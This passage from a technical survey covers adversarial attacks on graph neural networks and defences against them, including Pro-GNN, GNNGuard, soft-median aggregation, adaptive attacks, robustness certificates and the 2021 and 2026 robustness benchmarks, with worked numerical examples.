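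Entezari and colleagues built such an attack, LowBlow, which fooled their own defended network. They considered it noticeable because it distorted the graph's degree distribution. When they modified the attack to preserve that distribution, its changes to the graph again fell within the weak patterns that the defence discards.

The defence also needs a matrix that takes far more memory than the original list of edges, because the approximation gives some weight to most pairs of nodes, including pairs without an edge. *DefenseVGAE* reports that this defence did not always perform well on clean data.

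### Pro-GNN

A graph that has been cleaned in advance may not be the best one for the classifier. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, therefore clean the graph and train the model together. Their method, Pro-GNN, starts from a poisoned adjacency matrix A, unaltered features and the training labels. It produces a new matrix S, with entries between 0 and 1, and a GNN trained on S. Together, S and the GNN's parameters θ minimise

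L_train(θ, S) + β₁‖S − A‖² + β₂ Σ Sᵢⱼ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² + β₃‖S‖* + β₄‖S‖₁

The terms have these effects:

- L_train is the ordinary training loss, which makes S useful for classification.
- ‖S − A‖² adds up the squared changes to the matrix. It keeps S close to the observed graph, since the attacker can have changed only a small part of it.
- The sum over pairs of nodes is large when S gives a heavy weight to an edge between nodes with different features x. Dividing by √d, where d is a node's total edge weight in S, stops nodes with many links from dominating.
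- ‖S‖* is the sum of the singular values, and making it small favours a graph with few patterns.
- ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries, and making it small favours a graph with few edges.

The numbers β₁ to β₄ weight the terms. Training starts with S = A and alternates between updating the GNN and updating the graph. To update the graph, Pro-GNN takes a gradient step on the first three terms. It then subtracts one constant from every singular value of S and another from every entry, setting any negative result to zero each time, and caps the entries at 1.

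The last three terms come from observations of Metattack. Jin and colleagues found that it linked nodes with different features and quickly raised the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Deleting the edges it had added lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones. But another attacker could choose edges that avoid both effects. Pro-GNN is also computationally demanding because S has an entry for every pair of nodes, which Feng and colleagues cite as a reason it scales poorly to large graphs.

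### GNNGuard

GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik published in 2020, leaves the input graph alone and recalculates the edge weights in every layer. It uses the nodes' current representations, so the weights can change as the model learns. The released code works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the two ends of each edge, and remove the edge for this layer if the similarity is below 0.1.
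2. Divide each node's remaining similarities by their sum.
3. Add a self-loop with weight 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of remaining neighbours, and replace every non-zero weight w with eʷ.
4. Average the result with the previous layer's weights, in a proportion learned during training.

A graph convolutional layer then uses these weights in place of A. Suppose a node's three neighbours have similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. GNNGuard removes the third. The other two get weights of 0.89 and 0.11 in step 2, and 2.43 and 1.12 in step 3. The first neighbour is eight times as similar as the second, but its final weight is only about twice as large. Most of the protection therefore comes from the cutoff, and a hostile neighbour just above it keeps considerable influence.

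GNNGuard assumes that genuine neighbours have similar features. On Chameleon, one of the heterophilous graphs in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, it removed every edge. No attack then changed any predictions, because the model had stopped using the graph. The score of zero misclassifications means little, since a network that doesn't use edges would get the same score.

### Replacing the mean

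A graph convolutional network combines neighbours' values with a weighted mean, which an attacker can move as far as they like with a single extreme value. Suppose a node has neighbours with scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker adds one with score h. With equal weights, the mean is (3.8 + h)/5, which is 0.56 for h = −1 and −19.24 for h = −100. The median is 0.9 in both cases. A minority of hostile neighbours can shift the median only within the range of the genuine scores.

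An attack that only adds edges between existing nodes cannot give a node a neighbour with more extreme features than those already in the graph. The danger of an unlimited shift is greatest when an attacker injects nodes and chooses their features.

Node representations have many dimensions, so there is no single obvious median. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) starts from the medoid, the neighbour with the smallest total distance to all the others. Using only the medoid would discard the information in the other neighbours, so the paper's soft medoid includes every neighbour, with a weight that falls exponentially with its total distance to the rest.

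A later version, the soft median, is cheaper to compute. It takes the median of each feature separately and multiplies a neighbour's usual weight by a factor proportional to

e^(−c/T)

where c is the neighbour's distance from that median and T controls how quickly the weight falls. In the example with five neighbours and T = 0.5, the soft median is 0.93 for h = −1 and 0.94 for h = −100. The more extreme neighbour does less harm because it gets almost no weight. The attacker does better with a moderate score such as h = 0.4, which lowers the result to 0.89. Robust aggregation thus limits the damage per edge without removing it, and it gives no such guarantee once hostile neighbours make up half the total. A node with two genuine links reaches that point after two added edges.

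RUNG, which Hou, Feng and colleagues introduced in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2024), tries to remove the remaining influence of distant neighbours. It treats message passing as an optimisation problem in which each edge pulls the representations at its ends together. If the penalty for a difference y is y², the pull grows with y, so extreme neighbours pull hardest. If the penalty is y itself, every edge pulls equally hard. One hostile edge then does limited harm, but the harm from many edges adds up. RUNG uses

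ρ(y) = y − y²/(2γ) if y < γ, and γ/2 otherwise

where γ is a chosen threshold. The strength of the pull is the slope of this curve, 1 − y/γ, which reaches zero at y = γ. With γ = 2, an edge with a difference of 0.5 has a pull of 0.75, one with a difference of 1.5 has a pull of 0.25, and one with a difference of 3 has none. RUNG solves the problem in repeated steps, each of which acts as a layer and recalculates the edge weights. Like GNNGuard, it can ignore an edge completely, but an edge's influence fades out gradually as the difference grows.

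### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the model's architecture and changes the graphs it learns from. Its objective is

minimise over θ the maximum over A′ in Φ(A) of L(f_θ(A′, X), Y)

where Φ(A) contains every graph within the perturbation budget. The inner problem is an evasion attack. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, describes the procedure as two alternating steps: find changes to the graph that raise the loss, then update the model to lower the loss on the changed graph. The output is an ordinary GNN with different weights. The method assumes that the attack used in training is strong enough to stand in for the attacks that the model will face.

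Adversarial training is a standard defence on images, but early results on graphs were disappointing. The 2018 attack paper by Dai and colleagues tried a substitute that needs little compute, dropping edges during training. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues, this reduced the attacks' success only slightly. Xu and colleagues reported better results in 2019, but they combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a model's own predictions serve as labels for unlabelled nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, attributes the gains up to that point to such additions.

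Poisoning is also a problem for adversarial training, which needs a clean graph around which to search for attacks. If the attacker has already altered the graph, the defender trains the model to keep its predictions stable around the altered version, which could reinforce the attack.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, traced part of the problem to the transductive setting, where the model sees the test nodes' clean links during training, before the attacker changes them. A defender could be perfectly robust by saving the clean graph and ignoring the altered one. Experiments in this setting can therefore favour models that memorise the graph, which doesn't help when new nodes arrive.

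They moved to the inductive setting and used GNNs that learn how much weight to give to neighbours at different distances. Unlike a fixed averaging rule, these models can adapt to hostile edges. The attack they used in training limited the changes around each node as well as in the whole graph. With this setup, they report that adversarial training was among the best defences against altered edges. This suggests that the early failures came mostly from how researchers had applied the method.

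### Attacks built for each defence

Until 2022, most tests of these defences used attacks computed on an undefended network. Such a test shows whether a defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the main approaches, usually the most cited in each category. They left out adversarial training. In their tests, the attacker knew the data, the model, its weights and the defence.

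| Defence | How it works | How the team adapted the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Searched only among edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Uses a low-rank approximation | Favoured edges that survive the approximation |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a new graph | Used several trained copies and ignored the singular-value term |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly blanked features and rewards consistent predictions | Fixed the randomness and started from an attack on Pro-GNN |
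| GNNGuard | Reweights edges by similarity | Computed gradients for removed edges too |
| RGCN | Gives each node a mean and a variance, and trusts uncertain features less | Used gradients directly, with a small numerical correction |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Uses the soft median on a smoothed graph | Measured distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge had a gradient |

These changes applied only while the team searched for harmful edges. They always tested the resulting graph on the complete defence.

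SVD-GCN, the low-rank defence, shows why the search needed such care. The decomposition reacts so sharply to small changes that its gradient is almost useless. A standard gradient attack therefore finds poor edges, and the defence looks strong. The team replaced the approximation of the altered graph with

(approximation of A) + δA ∘ W

where δA contains the attacker's changes and ∘ multiplies matching entries. W estimates how much of each change survives the approximation. This version has a usable gradient, and it led the attacker to many edges that connect to high-degree nodes. With 2% of the edges changed, the defended model's accuracy on a version of Cora was below 24%.

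Attacking Pro-GNN took more trial and error. Edge flips that harmed one trained copy often failed against another trained from a different random start, so the team trained several copies and picked one at random for each step of the attack. For poisoning, they combined projected gradient descent with Metattack's unrolled training to make Meta-PGD, which often beat Metattack because it could revise early changes. For single targets, the best attack was usually much simpler. It tries every edge flip next to the target or one of its neighbours, keeps the most harmful, and repeats. It needs no gradient, so it adapts automatically to any defence.

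The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. For attacks on the whole test set, the team plotted accuracy against attack budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, so a model that does no better than that network scores zero. For attacks on single targets, they used the area under the curve of correct predictions.

Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended graph convolutional network, and most of the others were about equal to it, so a 40% drop does not mean that the defences kept 60% of their advantage. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their original papers had reported. GRAND's advantage was clearer on Citeseer than on Cora. The team had tuned the defences to withstand adaptive attacks, so poor tuning doesn't explain these results. They also tuned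 the undefended network, which made it a stronger baseline than usual.

The main experiments used two small citation graphs and allowed changes only to edges. Few real attackers would have the complete knowledge assumed in these experiments, so some of these defences may still be useful against weaker attackers. But even an adaptive attack can miss the most harmful edge changes, so the defences that kept an advantage could still lose it against a stronger attack.

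Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence first try seriously to break it. This means finding which parts of the defence block or distort gradients, replacing those parts when searching for an attack, choosing a loss that rewards actual misclassification, and tuning the attack as carefully as the model. The effort can be modest, as a first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

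They also published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A model that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still be weak. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had contained only graphs made to attack the other defences.

### Adaptive tests of later defences

Adaptive testing has since become more common but is far from universal. Hou and colleagues attacked RUNG adaptively and reported that it held up better than earlier defences, but they were testing their own design. In the 2026 work on poisoning, PRAETORIAN's designers also attacked their own defence, but the tests of language-model features used no adaptive attack.

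Ngo and colleagues ran a partly adaptive test on several defences, including GNNGuard, the strongest in their benchmark on homophilous graphs, and RUNG, the strongest on heterophilous graphs. They computed the PR-BCD attack both on a fixed surrogate and on the defended model itself, and found only marginal differences between the two. They did not design attacks to get around each defence's main mechanism, because they wanted to study attackers who don't know which defence they face.

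The small difference is therefore weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would also have looked strong under a standard gradient attack on the defended model, because its weakness appeared only after its unstable gradient was replaced. The kind of similarity filter GNNGuard uses has already failed against a more specific attack, the 2022 injection attack with disguised nodes.

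## Certificates that prove a prediction cannot be changed

Several defences in the previous section looked strong until someone designed an adaptive attack against them. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction, whatever method the attacker uses.

Attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test nodes correctly, and an attack that may change five edges per target flips 30 of those predictions. The model's accuracy under the best possible attack is then at most 50%. If a certificate covers 35 of the correct predictions at the same budget, that accuracy is at least 35%. This lower bound is called the certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified. For the remaining 15 correctly classified nodes, nobody has found a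 successful attack or proved that none exists.

A certificate holds only for the threat model in its proof. If it covers only changes to features, for example, an attacker who adds edges can still change the prediction.

### Convex relaxation

The most direct approach is to calculate the lowest classification margin that an attacker could reach. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, did this for attackers who flip binary features, such as the words in a paper. The attacker may flip at most Q features in total and q at any one node. For a target with class y and each other class c, the worst case is

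m(c) = min over permitted X′ of f(X′, A)(y) − f(X′, A)(c)

where f gives the model's scores for the target. If m(c) is positive for every c, no permitted change can flip the prediction.

Finding this minimum exactly takes too much computation, because the features are binary and ReLU makes the problem non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann replaced the problem with an easier one whose minimum can't be higher than the true one. Features may take any value between 0 and 1, and the output of each ReLU may vary within a range. If the input to a ReLU can lie between −1 and 3, the output may lie anywhere between its true value and the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). For an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the relaxed problem allows anything up to 1.5. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

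Every real attack remains possible in the relaxed problem, so a positive minimum proves that the node is safe. A negative minimum may result from the relaxation alone, so it doesn't prove that a real attack exists. But the relaxed problem always has a best solution with binary features, and running the real network on those features shows whether the prediction flips.

Zügner and Günnemann could certify few nodes in ordinarily trained networks. They report that robust training raised robustness by up to a factor of four. Their method does not cover changes to edges. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) later proposed an alternative based on abstract interpretation, which tracks the set of values each part of the network could produce.

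### Randomised smoothing

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoided analysing the network's layers at all. Their method needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any GNN, and it covers both edges and features. For edges, it has five steps:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing edge with probability p₊.
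2. Run the GNN on the copy and record the predicted class.
3. Repeat this many times (a million in most of the experiments) and output the most frequent class.
4. Calculate a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, to allow for sampling error.
5. Calculate how far that share could fall after r changes by the attacker. If it stays above one half, the class still wins.

The last step is possible because the noise makes the clean and altered graphs hard to distinguish. In the simplest case, the noise only deletes edges, with p₋ = 0.8, and the winning class has 95% of the vote on the clean graph. If the attacker adds r edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability 0.8ʳ. The result is then like a noisy copy of the clean graph, so the winning class again gets 95%. If any added edge remains, the proof assumes the worst case, in which the GNN never predicts the winning class.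 The winning class's share is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.8ʳ, which is 0.61 for two added edges and 0.49 for three, so the certificate guarantees a majority for up to two added edges.

Suppose instead that the attacker removes r edges. A share 0.8ʳ of the clean graph's noisy copies already lack all of those edges, and these copies have the same distribution as noisy copies of the altered graph. The GNN gives another class on 5% of all the clean graph's noisy copies. Even if all of those errors fell within this group, its error rate would be at most 0.05/0.8ʳ. This bound is below one half for ten removed edges (0.47) but not for eleven (0.58), so the certificate covers ten.

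Noise that also adds edges creates more cases to consider. Bojchevski and colleagues group the noisy copies by how many of the attacker's r changed pairs the noise flips. Within a group, the ratio of a copy's probability under the clean graph to its probability under the altered graph is always the same. The calculation therefore needs only r + 1 groups, whatever the size of the graph. In an earlier method, the number of groups could grow with the square of the input size. On a set of images, the new calculation gave the same certified accuracy in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days.

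Separate rates for adding and deleting matter because most graphs are sparse. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, flipping each pair of papers between linked and unlinked with a probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random links, but it has only about six real ones. Features are sparse too, since a paper contains few of the possible words. With both rates at 0.1, certificates for a graph convolutional network covered an average of 2.03 feature changes. With a deletion rate (p₋) of 0.8 and an addition rate (p₊) of 0.01, they covered 12.65 deletions or 4.94 additions.

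Edge changes were harder to certify than feature changes, and added edges were the hardest. This fits the averaging example, where a few adversarial edges outnumbered a node's genuine ones. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to edge changes. A certificate against deletions can still help when a graph may already contain adversarial edges, because it proves that the smoothed model would make the same prediction without them.

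The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original GNN. It holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty because of the sampling in step 4. Certifying all of Cora-ML's test nodes took less than 25 minutes.

### Partition and voting

Both of these methods certify against evasion. Smoothing can also certify against poisoning if one treats training and prediction as a single function, but each noisy copy then requires training another model. Levine and Feizi proposed a simpler method for images in 2021. The defender splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and takes a vote over their predictions.

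If each poisoned item affects only one part, it affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result is therefore safe for

r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not.

Suppose 80 models cast 50 votes for "honest", 20 for "fraudulent" and 10 for other classes. If "honest" wins ties, the prediction is safe for up to 15 changes, after which the vote could stand at 35 to 35. If "fraudulent" wins ties, that tie would change the prediction, so it is safe for only 14. A unanimous vote of 80 is safe for at most 40 changes, so certifying a prediction against more changes takes more models.

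Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, adapted the method to graphs. They assign each label to a part by hashing the features of its node, and each edge by hashing the features of the nodes at its two ends. They assume the attacker cannot change features, so a poisoned item can't move other items between parts. An added or removed edge counts as one change and a rerouted edge as two. Training is deterministic, so a model whose part stays the same always casts the same vote, which makes the guarantee certain, unlike the one from smoothing.

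### Filling in sparse parts

Partitioning works well on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images. With 1,000 parts, it achieved a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels. Graph datasets have far fewer labels. Gosch and colleagues trained on 843 labels on Cora-ML, so splitting them into 80 parts leaves each model about ten labels for seven classes. Accuracy without any attack fell to about 40%, compared with 78.77% for an undivided model. Dividing the edges causes a similar problem, because splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 parts would leave about ten in each.

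Their solution is to add inferred labels and edges to each part. For labels, they start with label propagation, which repeats

S′ = αNS + (1 − α)Y

Y contains the part's known labels, S holds a score for every node and class, and N is the adjacency matrix, normalised as in a graph convolutional network but without self-loops. Each repetition spreads the scores to neighbours, while the second term pulls them back towards the known labels. The method then treats the 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class as labelled, trains a GNN on the enlarged set, adds that GNN's most confident predictions and trains again. Propagation comes first because, unlike a GNN, it doesn't have to learn anything from the ten labels.

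For edges, the method trains a GNN on the part's few links and then connects the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently assigns to the same class. It may add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph contains. A second GNN, trained on the enlarged graph, provides the part's vote.

All of this happens separately within each part. A false label can lead to many false inferred labels, but only in its own part, so it can change at most one vote.

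With these additions, accuracy without an attack typically returned to 70–80%. Across three kinds of GNN, this accuracy was around 80% with divided labels, 76% with divided edges and 67% with both. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly as the budget grew.

These ensembles may be more robust than the certificates show. Gosch and colleagues computed an attack on a single graph convolutional network and applied its edge changes to an ensemble of 800 models, whose accuracy hardly changed. But the attack was not adaptive, and they know of no established way to compute a gradient through so many separately trained models, so the ensemble's true accuracy under attack remains uncertain.

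The method also depends on homophily, because label propagation and the inferred edges both assume it. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class.

The label certificate scales to the arXiv graph, but the structure certificate doesn't. Each part took 67.8 seconds even when the method added only as many edges as the graph already had, so 800 parts would take about 15 hours on the same hardware. Certifying labels and edges together is difficult because small graphs can support only about ten parts, and the vote is then hardly safe against a single change.

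### The edge-ignoring baseline

Edge changes cannot affect a network that ignores edges, so its certified accuracy against them equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget. Gosch and colleagues therefore treat a structure certificate as empty wherever its certified accuracy is below that of such a network, and they leave those parts of the curves out of their plots. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that they measured without an attack or partitioning. APPNP is a GNN that makes predictions from features and then spreads those predictions along the edges.

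| Dataset | Network without edges | Graph convolutional network | APPNP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora-ML | 74.02 | 78.77 | 85.13 |
| Citeseer | 70.35 | 67.46 | 72.30 |
| Cora | 67.78 | 76.18 | 83.39 |
| PubMed | 73.09 | 83.66 | 87.49 |

On Cora-ML, the graph convolutional network starts less than five points above the baseline, which leaves little room for a useful certificate, and on Citeseer it starts below the baseline.

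Gosch and colleagues apply this test to an earlier partition method from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which covers added and deleted nodes as well as edges. One version sends all of a node's outgoing edges to the same part, so an injected node affects only one model, however many edges it has. Gosch and colleagues call the method's structure certificates "vacuous" for node classification because they fall below the baseline.

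Li and colleagues do not report results for a network without edges, so their paper alone is not enough to test the criticism. On Cora-ML, their ensemble of graph convolutional networks had 68% accuracy before any attack and, with 60 parts, a certified accuracy of 58.8% at 25 changes, both below the 74.02% baseline. On Citeseer, the ensemble's 67% accuracy is also below the baseline. The comparison supports the criticism but is rough, because Li and colleagues' undivided network reached only 73% on Cora-ML.

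On PubMed, their ensembles were 83% to 85% accurate before any attack, well above the 73.09% in the table. The criticism there rests on a re-run by Gosch and colleagues, who used Li and colleagues' code and data splits and found the method below the baseline on every dataset they tried. The published PubMed numbers don't confirm that result.

The objection to the certificates still holds under the wider threat model, because injected nodes without labels wouldn't affect a network that ignores edges either. Changed features would affect it, but Gosch and colleagues also object that every part contains all the nodes, so changing the features of one labelled node can alter every model. Li and colleagues exclude labelled nodes from those an attacker may add or delete, but don't say whether the exclusion applies to changed features.

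In their results for whole graphs on PROTEINS, a dataset of protein graphs with two classes, the version that divides edges had a certified accuracy of 74.4% with no changes, 51.8% with five changed edges and 26.0% with ten. An older voting method had a certified accuracy of only 20.5% at five changes. But at ten changes, the version that divides edges was worse than always predicting the more common class, which would be right at least half the time however the edges were changed.

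### Certificates for infinitely wide networks

A certificate could avoid partitioning by calculating exactly how poisoned data changes a trained model. This is possible for networks with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network is equivalent to using a simpler method that predicts from a fixed table of similarities between nodes, called the neural tangent kernel. A formula then gives the final predictions from the training data, without a long series of gradient steps.

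Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used this approach to certify predictions against poisoned node features. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, extended it to false labels. They turned the attacker's two-level problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an infinitely wide network, solving it gives the exact worst case, so a node that fails the test is vulnerable. Real networks are much narrower, and the proof doesn't carry over to those in the 2026 partition experiments, whose layers had only eight numbers per node.

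The label certificate also scales poorly. An attacker can choose 4 of 40 labels in 91,390 ways, but can choose 84 of Cora-ML's 843 training labels in more than 10¹¹⁰ ways. A solver can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the work can still grow very quickly. Gosch and colleagues put the limit at 100 to 200 training labels in one place, and at two-class tasks with 20 to 40 training labels in another.

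They compared the two label certificates on a two-class version of Cora-ML. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with standard deviations.

| Share of labels changed | Partition and voting | Infinitely wide network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 68.7 ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

With 20 to 40 labels, a 5% budget allows only one or two false labels. The partition result varied so much between runs that the difference in the first row means little. At 10%, partitioning did slightly better, but neither certificate is useful at that budget, because tossing a coin for each node would give about 50% accuracy and no false label could change the result.

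## How attacks and defences are tested

Certificates still cover few changes to links, so most claims about robustness rest on experiments, and the results depend heavily on how researchers set them up. In the 2018 experiments, a graph convolutional network classified only 1% of Nettack's targets on Cora correctly after retraining. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues ran Nettack against the same type of network on the same dataset, also with retraining, and the network classified about 37% of the targets correctly. They used a different budget of five changes per target, chose different targets and tuned the network first.

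A test of a targeted attack usually has five steps:

1. Split the graph's nodes into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train the victim with various settings, and keep the settings that give the highest accuracy on the validation set.
3. Choose targets among the test nodes that the victim classifies correctly.
4. Attack each target within the perturbation budget. To test poisoning, retrain the victim on the altered graph.
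5. Calculate the misclassification rate.

The misclassification rate counts only nodes that the victim model classified correctly before the attack. A defence can therefore score well even if it makes the model much less accurate on clean data, so the rate needs to appear next to the clean accuracy. When an attack targets the whole test set, researchers usually report accuracy instead.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

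*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) was the first large attempt at a common standard. It has public leaderboards for attacks and defences, and five datasets ranging from a version of Cora with 2,680 nodes to a citation graph with 659,574. The attacker can either modify the existing graph or inject new nodes, but only after the model has been trained.

In the setting Zheng and colleagues call black-box, the attacker can see the whole graph and the training labels but not the victim model, which the attacker can query only a limited number of times. This is closer to what other papers call grey-box, because the attacker has the training data. Training is inductive, which prevents defenders from memorising the test nodes in advance, something that was possible in an earlier competition.

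The benchmark also controls for the number of links each node has, called its degree. It excludes the 5% of nodes with the lowest degree and the 5% with the highest, divides the rest into three equal groups by degree, and draws a test set from each. On the largest graph, an injection attack called TDGIA cut the accuracy of an undefended graph attention network from 59.88% to 42.40% on the low-degree test set. On the high-degree set, accuracy fell only from 75.76% to 75.03%.

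Leaderboards rank defences by a weighted average of their accuracy under several attacks:

score = (a₁ + a₂/4 + a₃/9 + …)/(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

where a₁ is the accuracy under the most damaging attack, a₂ under the second most damaging, and so on. A defence with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% under three attacks scores 53.5%, while its plain average is 60%. This stops a defence from raising its score much by beating many weak attacks.

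Two general techniques did better than defences designed for graphs: layer normalisation, which rescales each node's features and representations, and adversarial training with injected nodes. With adversarial training, the graph attention network kept 67.69% accuracy under the TDGIA attack on the full test set of the largest graph, compared with 67.93% without an attack. But the team computed all attacks on an ordinary graph convolutional network and transferred them to the other models, so the result doesn't show how accurate the defended model would be under an attack computed on it directly.

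The benchmark deliberately left out poisoning. Poisoning papers usually require the altered graph to resemble the original, but Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes little sense, because a defender who has the original graph can train on it, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the altered graph with. This is a good argument against measuring "unnoticeability" by similarity to the original, but a weaker one against testing poisoning at all. A bank may well train on payments that a money launderer has already arranged, and an attack budget can also represent how much the launderer is able to change.

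The benchmark also omitted link prediction, graph classification and graphs with several types of node. Ngo and colleagues add that it did not cover attacks on chosen nodes or distinguish homophilous from heterophilous graphs.

### The 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues tried to fill those last gaps by testing six attacks and a simple baseline on four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones, using six datasets. For every dataset except the largest, they made five random splits, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They ran each experiment three times per split with 50 targets, so most of the published rates are based on 750 attacks. The largest graph had only one split, so its rates are based on 150.

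The study used 453,461 training runs, of which 354,501 (78%) were for choosing model settings and the other 98,960 were for the attacks. For a graph convolutional network alone, it compared 2,187 combinations of settings on each data split.

They thought this effort was necessary because earlier evaluations often used fixed settings, sometimes with only one split. They found no standard deviations in Nettack's original results and no public evaluation code for FGA. They also criticised the evaluation of GOttack, which four of them had worked on, for not using several random splits and for leaving out well-connected targets.

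Tuning the victim model changed misclassification rates by between −16.40% and +19.07%, with an average absolute change of 5.19%. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but tuning sometimes made models more robust on PubMed, especially GraphSAGE. Researchers who skip tuning can therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be against a model prepared for real use.

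### Which nodes to attack

Most studies follow Nettack's designers in targeting the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest classification margins, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. This method rarely selects nodes with many links, because a typical graph has few of them. Ngo and colleagues kept the two margin groups, reduced the random group to ten, and added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest.

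The new selection lowered misclassification rates by 9.8% on average, with the largest drop on PubMed. Poisoning attacks on the homophilous graphs caused misclassification of high-degree nodes at rates of only 0.05 to 0.28, averaged over the four undefended GNNs. On Cora, the average rate for the three strongest evasion attacks was 0.88 for nodes with one link, 0.61 for nodes with five and 0.18 for nodes with fifteen. The decline was uneven, with a rate of 0.47 for nodes with twelve links, but the standard deviation there was almost as large.

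Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstate how fragile GNNs are, particularly for real networks where nodes have more links than in Cora. Part of the difference comes from the attack budget, since they allowed one to five changes whatever the target's degree, while the original Nettack experiments allowed the degree plus two. In the averaging example from the first section, an attacker needs sixteen hostile links to outweigh fifteen supportive neighbours, so five are not enough. Well-connected nodes are therefore safer from an attacker limited to a fixed number of links, but not necessarily from one whose resources grow with the value of the target.

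The new selection isn't representative either. Ten of the 50 targets are the best-connected nodes, which make up well under 1% of Cora's test set. The average over the 50 targets therefore doesn't estimate the share of all nodes whose predicted class an attacker could change, and the rates for each group are more informative.

### Results with one changed edge

The table gives misclassification rates (in percent, with standard deviations) on Cora for evasion attacks that change one edge. In both columns, the attacker computes the changes on an undefended surrogate.

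| Attack | Graph convolutional network | GNNGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PR-BCD | 32.13 ± 3.50 | 8.13 ± 3.34 |
| Nettack | 29.60 ± 5.19 | 6.80 ± 4.77 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.20 ± 4.33 | 6.27 ± 4.13 |

The baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no gradients or surrogate model. It adds or removes an edge with equal probability. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and disconnects the one with the largest sum of feature values, including those of that neighbour's own neighbours. On Cora, it took 0.17 seconds for 50 targets, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 for PR-BCD.

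Against the undefended network, the optimised attacks were more than twice as effective as the baseline attack. Against GNNGuard, Nettack's advantage over the baseline was half a percentage point, or four more successes in 750 attempts. Across all the defended models in one set of comparisons, the baseline attack caused the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences are designed for optimised attacks and generalise badly to simpler ones. They also say the result casts doubt on how much the more complex attacks have gained. But an attack optimised on an undefended surrogate may lose its advantage when the victim works differently. In that case, the table would be evidence of poor transfer rather than of how little optimisation can achieve.

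Poisoning was usually more effective than evasion on undefended models. With one change, Nettack's average misclassification rate over the homophilous graphs rose from 27.76% under evasion to 32.48% under poisoning. This is an increase of 4.72 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms, although the paper calls it a "4.72% relative increase". The effect varied by dataset, and on PubMed the rate fell slightly, from 31.03% to 30.09%.

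GraphSAGE was the most robust of the undefended models. In evasion attacks with Nettack, its misclassification rate averaged 44.8% across one to five changes. Ma and colleagues also found it the most resistant to link attacks in separate poisoning tests.

### Heterophilous and large graphs

Nettack was the best attack on homophilous graphs, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven, but its average rank on heterophilous graphs was 5.48. FGA was the strongest attack overall on heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, when attacks could make one change against an undefended graph convolutional network, Nettack flipped 1.87% of targets, while PR-BCD flipped 69.87%. Nettack's reputation therefore comes largely from the kind of graph on which researchers first tested it.

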